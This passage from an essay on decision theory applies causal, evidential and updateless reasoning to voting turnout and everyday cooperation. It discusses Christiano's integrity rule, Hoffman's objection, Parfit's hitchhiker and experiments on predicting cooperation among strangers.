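The figure for the waverer comes from a C of 0.04 (0.1² ÷ 0.25) with each of 2 million other waverers. Because of habit, the people who are least sure what they will do get the most evidence from their own votes. Someone who has voted in every election since turning eighteen learns nothing about other people by voting again, though habitual voters are probably the ones who most enjoy the thought that millions are voting with them.

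Even the waverer should not count all 80,000. If she woke up bored by the campaign, she could already infer that other waverers were bored. Her final decision gives her only the evidence about them that her boredom had not already given.

### What the polls leave uncertain

How much anyone learns also depends on the assumed uncertainty of 2 points, which is 3.3 per cent of the expected votes in the example. The reader who estimated the chance of a tie in Pennsylvania was less uncertain. He expected 3.45 million votes for Kamala Harris, with a standard deviation of 80,000, or about 2.3 per cent, and 3.48 million for Donald Trump, with a standard deviation of 90,000. When officials had counted 99 per cent of the votes, Harris had 3.40 million and Trump 3.53 million. Each total was about 50,000 from his forecast, so the result gives no sign that his uncertainty was too small. Using 2.3 per cent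 in the example lowers s from 2 points to 1.4 and the extra votes from 17,000 to about 8,000. Some of his uncertainty was also about which candidate people would choose, so the uncertainty about turnout alone should be lower still.

Turnout varies more than that from one election to the next. According to a 2024 briefing by the bank MUFG, *US Election Update A Turnout Election if There Ever Was One*, nearly 67 per cent of Americans voted in 2020, the highest rate since 1900. Turnout was about six points lower in 2016 and about two points lower in 2024. Someone who knew only the previous result might reasonably use an s of 4 points, which would give 67,000 extra votes instead of 17,000, though she could get most of that evidence more reliably from the news.

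One objection is that polls and past results make one more vote negligible as evidence. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that swing states remain uncertain despite the polls. But the winner can be uncertain even when turnout isn't, for example if many voters haven't chosen a candidate. A better reply is that turnout is one of the things polls measure worst. MUFG notes that polling errors often come from mistaken assumptions about how many people in each group will vote. A poll of 1,000 people can't correct this mistake if respondents say they will vote and then stay home.

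The paper also replies that extra information can strengthen the link, such as polls showing that other voters are weighing the same considerations as she is. Other voters may well be doing so, but polls that show this usually also show how those voters are leaning.

### Whose time counts

The evidential argument matters most to a selfish voter. If her party's victory in the example would be worth $10,000 to her, her own ballot has an expected value of less than a cent to her. The news of a net 5,000 extra votes for her party is worth about $42. If voting takes an hour that she values at $20, she should vote according to evidential theory but not according to causal theory.

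An altruist also has to count other people's time. If she votes, she should expect about 17,000 more people on her side and 12,000 more opponents to spend an hour each voting. That is 29,000 hours for a net gain of 5,000 votes, or nearly six hours per vote. On a causal calculation, she spends one hour and her side gains one vote. So if she cares about everyone's time as much as her own, evidential theory gives her a weaker case for voting than causal theory does. A commenter on *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, a LessWrong forum post, thinks something similar about very close elections. A vote in a swing state can do a great deal of good on causal grounds, in the commenter's view, but the benefit per voter tends to be lower when one counts everybody who decides alike.

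Surveys suggest that many voters are at least partly altruistic. In the 2001 British Election Study, which Edlin and colleagues cite, 25 per cent of people thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families, and 66 per cent thought it was a good way to help groups such as pensioners and disabled people. Turnout is also higher in close elections, as the formula with d predicts. This is also consistent with evidential theory, since extra votes from like-minded people matter more when the race is close. Higher turnout doesn't establish that voters calculate anything, because campaigns and journalists also work harder in close races.

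### Voting for the worse candidate

If a vote matters only as evidence of who will win, evidential decision theory can imply that one should vote for the candidate one hopes will lose. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* describes an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random and finds that she has always backed the loser. Her vote for the worse candidate would then be evidence that the better one will win.

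According to the paper, this result is odd but unsurprising, and few people could be in her position. For example, if one person in a group of ten always does the opposite of the other nine, each of those nine still agrees with eight people and disagrees with only one.

She also has less evidence than she thinks. Someone who chooses at random between two candidates has a 1 in 32 chance of backing the loser five times in a row. Among a million such voters, about 31,000 will have that record by luck, and about as many will have backed five winners. A long losing record should therefore hardly change what she expects from her next vote, and the same is true for the paper's other example, the voter who has always backed the winner. Shevlin's voter is different because the forecasters picked her before the election, using a method that had worked in earlier races.

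### Who belongs to the reference class

Debate about voting on LessWrong has mostly concerned whose decisions correlate with one's own. Some users favour logical decision theory, a family of views that includes updateless decision theory. On these views, a person should choose as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons the way she does. A voter should therefore weigh what all their votes would achieve against the time and effort it would take them all to vote. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems*, an online reference page, suggests that voting may be the most realistic problem of this kind, because a large electorate probably contains some people similar to any given voter.

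The cohort view and evidential theory treat past elections differently. For an evidential theorist, each turnout figure she reads lowers C, because she has already seen much of what people like her do. A logical decision theorist doesn't lower C for this reason, because she asks what would happen if reasoning like hers led to voting or to not voting, whatever she has read. This can make voting look far more valuable, but only if she can say who reasons as she does.

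*Humans do acausal coordination all the time* takes a broad view of who belongs to the cohort. It argues that people who ask "what if everyone stayed at home?" are already reasoning about others who think like them, and that they recycle for the same reason. The post also tries to explain why hardly anyone voluntarily pays extra tax, even among people who want taxes to rise. Its explanation is that so few people do it that nobody can think of herself as part of a group deciding together.

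Several commenters disagreed. One called the number of people who vote because of any formal reasoning "a rounding error", and compared most voters to rocks with the word "Vote" painted on them. Another thought that talk about everyone staying at home was a vague appeal to loyalty, made by people who would vote regardless of the argument. The same commenter explained the taxes more simply, saying that voting is normal and paying extra tax isn't.

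A commenter from New Zealand gave an example of someone reasoning this way. He had considered voting for a small party called TOP, and guessed that perhaps 30 per cent or more of its potential voters were reasoning as he was. He expected its vote to fall, so he didn't vote for it, and it then got about half as many votes as before. The result fits his forecast, but it doesn't show that other people's decisions were correlated with his. An ordinary voter who doesn't want to waste her vote on a small party would have done the same.

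Even a small cohort can have some value. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the 10 million supporters decides by such reasoning, making a cohort of 1,000. If they all made the same choice, their votes would raise the party's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points, worth $8 to the woman with $10,000 at stake. But people who reason in roughly the same way won't all reach the same conclusion. With a C of 0.1 between them, the value to her falls to about 80 cents.

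The greater difficulty is that acting on the argument can break the correlation it relies on. Imagine an economist who has always stayed at home because one vote won't decide anything. She reads about decision theory, changes her mind and votes. Her colleagues haven't read it, so they stay at home as usual, and her vote is almost no evidence of what they will do. The same is true of a bored waverer who votes because of the argument. Other waverers share her boredom, which still suggests that they will stay at home.

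Defenders of the cohort view reply that the theory only removes causal theory's objection to voting. Without that objection, the voter acts on ordinary reasons such as duty and loyalty, which she shares with millions of people who have never heard of either theory. This is plausible for someone who would have voted if nobody had ever told her that voting was pointless. But if she knows that about herself, she is close to being a habitual voter and learns little from her decision.

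### Influence within the household

The woman does not cause any of the extra votes in these examples. But she can influence whether the people she lives with vote, and a causal theorist can count that effect in full. In Nickerson's canvassing experiments, 60 per cent of the propensity to vote passed to the other voter in the household. For example, if a canvasser's visit made the person at the door 10 percentage points more likely to vote, the other person became about 6 points more likely to vote.

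Couples might also vote alike because like-minded people marry each other, or because both partners get the same leaflets. Nickerson randomly assigned households to hear about either voting or recycling, which made these similarities equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the difference in turnout.

Some of the 60 per cent may still reflect the canvasser's direct influence on the second person, who may have overheard the appeal or been told about it, and responded to that instead of to the first person's decision. Dahlgaard et al., in *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, tried to reduce this problem in two large Danish experiments by sending text messages, which are less likely to reach anyone but the phone's owner.

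If Nickerson's figure applied to any decision to vote, a woman living with just her husband, who supports the same party, would add about 1.6 votes to its total by voting. In the example with 12 million voters, her chance of deciding the election would rise from 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 750,000. She would have to vote before he had decided whether to. If he supported the other party, her net contribution would fall to about 0.4 of a vote.

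## Cooperation explained by being predictable

Almost nobody outside a voter's household responds to whether she votes, but most promises and favours pass between people who know something about each other. A woman lends money to a friend who has repaid her before, or tells a secret to a colleague who seems discreet. If she judges people well, her trust will tend to correlate with their honesty, just as the farmer's trust in passers-by correlates with the money in her cash box. On this view, people cooperate mainly because others learn what they are like and treat them accordingly, and it hardly matters whether two strangers think alike.

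### A secret told in confidence

Suppose a woman tells a colleague in confidence that she is looking for another job. He has a friend who would love to have her current job and, if told, could start preparing for it now. Telling the friend would do some good, and the woman might never find out. She had several reasons to trust him, and each gives him a different reason to keep quiet.

She has told him things before, and he kept them to himself. If she finds out that he talked this time, she will stop confiding in him, which gives him one reason to keep quiet. His reputation gives him another, since other people who hear that he talked will tell him less. A causal theorist can count both reasons, because they concern what his choice will cause.

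She also trusted him because people like him had kept her secrets. If he talks and she finds out, she will be warier of both him and people like him, and he may mind having done that to them. His choice is also evidence of whether people like him keep the secrets he tells them. This evidence comes from the correlation C again, and a causal theorist gives it no weight.

Finally, she judged his character from his manner, and perhaps by imagining his position and working out what he would do. If she is good at this, she would probably have said nothing to a man who was going to talk. But she has already told him, and nothing he does now can change that, so a causal theorist ignores this reason. An evidential theorist ignores it too, because the colleague already knows that she trusted him, and his choice gives him no further evidence about her trust. Updateless theory counts it, because it evaluates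 his choice by the policy he would have chosen before she spoke.

### Christiano's rule

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, proposed a moral theory that treats all these channels alike. It recommends whatever would have the best results if the theory recommended it. A friend would not confide in someone whose theory recommended betrayal, so the theory recommends keeping the friend's secrets.

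Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, turned this into practical advice for people who judge acts by their results. They should choose the act whose consequences they like best, while pretending that choosing an act makes everyone know they are the kind of person who chooses it. When considering whether to talk, the colleague would then imagine that the woman had known he would. She would have told him nothing, and he would have lost her confidence along with any good it could do.

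The rule allows some lies and broken promises. Christiano would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away what he wanted to hide. He also thinks it is fine to say something unkind behind a person's back if that person wouldn't mind knowing that he says such things in such situations. He doesn't take the pretence literally, either. If he and someone else were trying to name the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't expect to succeed just because picking 17 "made" the other person know he would pick it.

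He accepts that a decision cannot change what people thought beforehand, but argues that pretending that it can still gives roughly the right answers. Other people's expectations of him must all come from past dealings, reputation, experience of similar people, reasoning about him or reading his character. Each of these gives him some reason to act with integrity, so he thinks that adding up these reasons should lead to about the same decisions as the pretence.

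A simple model shows when this works. Suppose a friend's trust in a man depends equally on the last ten things she saw him do with a secret. Keeping today's secret can't affect the trust that led her to tell him, but it will make up a tenth of her trust on each of the next ten occasions. If the friendship lasts that long, he eventually gets all the credit that the pretence gives him at once. If she has only two more secrets to tell, he gets a fifth of it.

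### When discovery is unlikely

Christiano argues that discovery should do about ten times as much damage when the chance of detection was 5 per cent as when it was 50 per cent, so a betrayal that will probably stay hidden may not be the exception it seems to be. Someone who wants to deter the less detectable betrayal equally well has to threaten a penalty ten times as large, though imposing large penalties may harm her too much. She also learns the outcome of such cases only a tenth as often, so each one she learns about should count for nearly ten times as much. People also tend to think that cheating reveals more about someone's character when he was unlikely to get caught.

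The model with ten observations supports the point about scarce data. If the friend learns what the man did with half of her secrets, a betrayal she discovers stays among her last ten observations for about 20 further secrets. If she learns about only one in twenty, it stays there for about 200. The expected loss of trust is then the same:

at 50 per cent: 0.5 × 20 × 1/10 = 1

at 5 per cent: 0.05 × 200 × 1/10 = 1

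But few friendships last for 200 secrets. If this one ends after 20, the expected loss at 5 per cent falls to 0.1, while at 50 per cent it is still 1. The friend can also learn from other people's experience of him, or of people like him, which makes up part of the difference. Some of the loss then falls on people like him.

One critic of the essay also doubted that people adjust their disapproval this way, because they can rarely tell how likely a wrongdoer thought he was to get caught.

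Christiano would have hardly any of these reasons left if nobody could ever learn what he did, and the people affected knew nothing about him or anyone like him. He thinks such cases are extremely rare, because all these conditions must hold at once, and that even a small chance of discovery makes behaving badly a much worse choice. He is also happy to do a little more than self-interest requires, because his integrity helps people he cares about and a simple habit is easier than working out when he could get away with something.

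He acknowledges that some of the channels matter to him only because he follows updateless theory. He roughly guesses that decision theory explains about a third of how practical questions like this come out.

### Hoffman's objection and Christiano's revisions

Hoffman (2017), in *Taking integrity literally*, agrees with much of this but thinks the rule gives other people's expectations too much power. Suppose someone in Nazi-occupied Europe is considering hiding Anne Frank's family in the attic. Nazi neighbours would be appalled to learn that this person was willing to do so, and the rule seems to count their reaction as a reason not to. Christiano replied that the person can imagine the neighbours learning only that he or she would act subversively if he or she were a dissident, not that there is a dissident next door.

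Hoffman answers that letting the neighbours know even this would be dangerous, because regimes and groups that demand conformity punish anyone who seems to have independent principles. A person who follows the rule would therefore give in to any group threatening enough. Hoffman thinks the neighbours' disappointment should have practical weight but almost no moral weight.

This is a good objection to the rule as a guide to right and wrong. The view still works well as an explanation of behaviour, since people who care how others see them will meet vicious expectations as well as decent ones. But predictability by itself explains why people conform, and it explains cooperation only where others want it.

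Hoffman also thinks the rule leaves out integrity of character, which includes keeping one's beliefs separate from the wish to look good. For example, people who are running late often give too early an arrival time, which Christiano had explained as an unconscious attempt to make the delay look like bad luck instead of poor planning. Hoffman learned to stop doing this by imagining the journey without hoping for any particular result, and he now often arrives before the time he gave. His friends can rely on his estimates because he no longer shapes them to please anyone.

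Six years after publishing the essay, Christiano still endorsed it but was less sure of the details. He had become more sympathetic to moral norms that don't rest on consequences, and thought some of his earlier attempts to derive them from consequences were motivated reasoning. In 2016 he was willing to take revenge on people who had wronged him thinking they would get away with it, even if revenge did no direct good. He later limited this mostly to people who had agreed to a penalty in advance, for example by signing a contract. He had also grown more sympathetic to the argument that one's choice is evidence about very large numbers of similar people, so his later position gives similarity more weight than the essay did.

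### Parfit's hitchhiker

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what causal reasoning can and can't explain. A woman is stranded in the desert without money. A selfish driver who is good at reading faces offers to take her to town if she pays him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He will leave her in the desert if he thinks she won't pay. Once she is in town, paying him gains her nothing.

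A causal theorist may still have reasons to pay. The driver might tell other people about her, or she might need another lift next week. She could have bound herself before he decided, by signing a contract or handing over her watch as security. Better still, she could have spent years becoming someone who keeps promises automatically. Causal theorists recommend acquiring that habit, just as they recommend becoming a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction. Nearly everyone who pays such a debt in real life probably has at least one of these reasons.

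They don't cover a woman who has signed nothing, will never see the driver again and has no settled habit. The driver has already made his prediction, so a causal theorist in her position keeps the money. An evidential theorist does too, because she can see that she is in town. She could have treated her decision as evidence about the lift only while she was still waiting for it. (A causal theorist would have a reason to pay if she thought she might be a figure in the driver's imagination, still waiting for him to decide. Real drivers don't imagine their passengers in that much detail.)

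An updateless theorist pays, and the driver doesn't have to be especially perceptive. Suppose the lift is worth $1,000,000 to her. Let p be the chance that he picks her up if her policy is to pay, and q the chance if it is not. With each policy she can expect:

from paying: p × ($1,000,000 − $1,000)

from not paying: q × $1,000,000

Paying is the better policy if p − q is greater than 0.001 × p, so the driver only needs to be slightly better than chance at spotting people who won't pay.

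### How well strangers predict cooperation

In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can read each other in this way. Ninety-nine students talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem friendly. Each student then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were more accurate than chance.

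Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two later ones by other researchers and three of their own, for a total of about 700 participants and nearly 1,400 predictions. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high (plausible range 1.34 to 3.57) when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected. Predictions showed no accuracy in one of the six experiments, which included the largest groups. These figures leave out players who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them.

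An odds ratio of 2.19 is a modest effect. If players predict cooperation from half of the people who will defect, they predict it from about 69 per cent of those who will cooperate. The gap can be at most about 19 percentage points with this ratio, and at most 31 with the ratio at the top of the plausible range.

This gap limits the reciprocity term, R. Like C, R measures how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if the chooser does, but it counts only the part that comes from the other player predicting the chooser's choice and responding to that prediction. If everyone cooperated exactly when they expected their partner to, R would be at most about 0.19 after a conversation like these. That is more than enough for the hitchhiker but well below the 0.5 that a selfish player needs in the $10 game. R is even smaller if some partners ignore their own predictions, or if a player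 already knows about the friendly mood that her partner has noticed.

Players who don't know that a game is coming seem to reveal even less about what they will do. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three and then surprised them with the $10 game, played for $3. The students cooperated in two thirds of their choices. When they guessed what each partner had done towards them, they were right 109 times out of 206. Random guesses with the same share of cooperation would have been right about 108 times, and always guessing cooperation would have been right 136 times.

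Most of these students apparently based their guesses on their own choices, since 87 per cent of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to the same partner. They may have been projecting, or they may have wanted to justify their own choice. Over 90 per cent of players treated both partners alike, so there was a consistent tendency to detect. But four gestures that earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness, such as crossing the arms and touching the face, did not predict players' choices. After Manson and colleagues adjusted for the guesser's own choice, they found that students expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative traits.

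*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* gives a reason to expect such mixed results. It describes an evolutionary arms race between the ability to read other people and the ability to mislead them, in which either side could gain an advantage.

A prediction can also come true because the other person knows about it. Slepian and Ames (2016) collected 900 observations of trustworthy or untrustworthy behaviour and found that judgments based on people's faces predicted how they behaved. People expected others to see them as trustworthy or untrustworthy and intended to act accordingly. Someone who has always looked honest may get used to being trusted and become honest as a result. In such cases the expectation comes before the conduct and causes it in the ordinary way.

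### Whether friends predict each other well enough

Friends should predict each other's choices better than strangers do, but the experiments included few friends. When Sparks and colleagues reanalysed one earlier experiment, they found that players who already knew each other had predicted every choice correctly. In one of their own experiments, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 74.5 per cent expected by chance. Both groups were too small to show whether knowing someone improves prediction.

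Christiano doubts that prediction alone gives people much reason to cooperate in a game played once. This reason exists only if the other player's forecast depends on what the chooser will actually do and the other player is willing to return the cooperation he expects. Christiano thinks people will rarely meet the first condition without much better tools for predicting each other. A commenter disagreed, saying that he could tell quite well which of his friends would cooperate and that he faced several decisions a week with roughly this structure. He added that most people are honest about how they reason in such cases, so one can ask them.

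Christiano replied that a forecast also depends on the chooser's past behaviour and on experience of similar people, and today's decision cannot change either. He therefore thinks R must be far below 1 for an evidential decision theorist, though an R above 0.5 would not be absurd for an updateless one.

Both of them could be right, because accurate predictions don't require a high R. Suppose a man has kept 98 of the last 100 secrets his friend told him, and she predicts that he will keep the next one. She will nearly always be right, but she would make the same prediction if he were about to talk, so R is zero for this decision. For R to be high, she would have to notice whatever makes this occasion different, which is also what he himself is least sure of. His record still gives him a strong causal reason to keep quiet, because he could lose her future confidences by talking.

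Another commenter questioned whether prediction and similarity are separate reasons to cooperate. A person's ancestors may have become kind because they kept meeting people who were kind for the same reasons, so inherited kindness already contains a sort of prediction about others. Christiano thinks the distinction is clear enough. He argues that meeting kind people makes it sensible to be kind only if they are kind to those they expect kindness from, and in that case the reason to be kind is that others can predict it.

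Causal and evidential reasons to cooperate can also work together when a prediction is crude. A farmer with a roadside egg stall can't judge each passer-by, but she may know that about nine in ten people on her road pay. A walker who takes eggs without paying leaves her with less money and makes her slightly less trusting. If she closes the stall, everyone who uses the road loses. A walker who cares about those people therefore has a causal reason to pay, even though nobody could identify him. An evidential theorist would add that the walker's choice is a sign of how many others are paying, and therefore of whether the stall will survive.

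### Generosity when a meeting might be repeated

None of this explains why people are kind to strangers they will never see again. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a tourist who tips a waiter in a country she doesn't plan to revisit. No law requires it, the waiter can't repay her, and nobody she knows is watching.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that evolution would produce such people because nobody can be sure that a meeting won't be repeated. They simulated populations of 500 agents who met in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, some pairs for a single round and others for more. Each agent saw an unreliable cue about which kind of pair it was in, and used it to form the most accurate belief possible. Agents that chose to cooperate did so in the first round,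 then copied their partner's last move. Agents with higher earnings left more offspring.

At first, agents almost never cooperated if they believed the meeting would last a single round, but over 10,000 generations they came to do so more often. In the runs below, an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and its partner gained 3, and half of all pairs met repeatedly.

| Chance that an agent who believed in a single round was wrong | Average length of a repeated meeting | How often such agents came to cooperate |
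|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

The payoffs show why. Let r be the chance that the meeting is a repeated one and n its average number of rounds. With a partner who is willing to cooperate, an agent that cooperates earns 2 points in every round, while one that defects earns 3 points once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if:

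r × 2 × (n − 1) > 1

When repeated meetings last 10 rounds, r only has to be above 5.6 per cent, and when they last 5, above 12.5 per cent. These thresholds are low because an agent loses only one point by being wrongly generous but a whole partnership by being wrongly selfish. All three rows of the table meet this condition.

In further simulations by Delton and colleagues, agents had to act on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe that a meeting was a single round could evolve. The agents became very hard to convince, and they cooperated in about 60 per cent of single-round meetings while defecting in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

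Similarity doesn't explain the cooperation in these simulations, because the researchers paired agents at random and cooperators got no advantage from being matched with each other. Delton and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to acts that nobody seems to be watching, since people can also be wrong about whether they are being watched. The simulations show that this kind of generosity could have evolved, though not that it did so in humans. They also explain the tourist's impulse to tip without justifying it. If she is a causal theorist who doesn't care about the waiter, and she is right that she will never return, she still has no reason to tip.

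According to *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, people give less to others when they have stronger signs that nobody can find out. We would expect this if they were guarding against the loss of useful partners. If they gave because their own choices were evidence of what similar people do, they would have no reason to give less in private, since a secret gift is at least as good evidence as a public one.

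Gifts in the dictator game are also hard to explain by similarity. One player divides some money and the other only receives a share, so a selfish giver can't be hoping for a helpful move from the other player. Many people give anyway. *Humans expect generosity* reports experiments in which participants expected strangers to give, and these expectations correlated with how generous people were. Kindness or an inherited habit of generosity could explain such gifts.

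### How much is left for similarity

Similarity adds little to explaining why people who know each other cooperate. The colleague has enough causal reasons to keep the woman's secret, and he would have them even if he were nothing like her.

In a single game between strangers, similarity may add some reason to cooperate. Suppose C is 0.1, about the figure for the honesty of two compatriots, and R is 0.19. By the rough sum from the life-and-death game, an updateless player should cooperate if K + C + R is above 0.5, so her kindness K only has to be above 0.21, while a causal theorist's has to be above 0.5. But both correlations are generous guesses, and someone who knows her own inclinations and takes them into account should use lower ones.

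The best evidence that people act on something besides predictability comes from Shafir and Tversky's experiment. Players cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's move than when they knew the other had cooperated. Reputation can't explain this difference, because the games were equally private in both cases. The chance of meeting again can't explain it either. But the difference was smaller in later experiments, and evidential reasoning is only one possible explanation of it.

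Voting leaves more room for similarity, because hardly anyone can predict and respond to one voter. Outside her household, R is close to zero. Her ballot is secret. Official records may show whether she voted, but few people will look her up, and she can lie to those who ask. Political parties do predict each group's turnout, and probably pay more attention to groups that vote reliably, but in a group of two million, her vote changes turnout by 0.00005 percentage points.

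Predictability could still explain why she votes. She may have become dutiful because her family and friends noticed and rewarded it, and she may keep the habit when she votes, even though they can't see her do it. The evidence that voters reason from similarity is weaker. In Acevedo and Krueger's study, such reasoning was only weakly linked to whether students intended to vote.

Habit gives no reason to vote to a selfish person in a safe state who is unsure whether to go to the polls today. Nobody has predicted her vote or will reward it, and it will almost certainly not change the result. Apart from a sense of duty or the pleasure of taking part, her only possible reason to vote is that her choice is correlated with the choices of other people who are also unsure.
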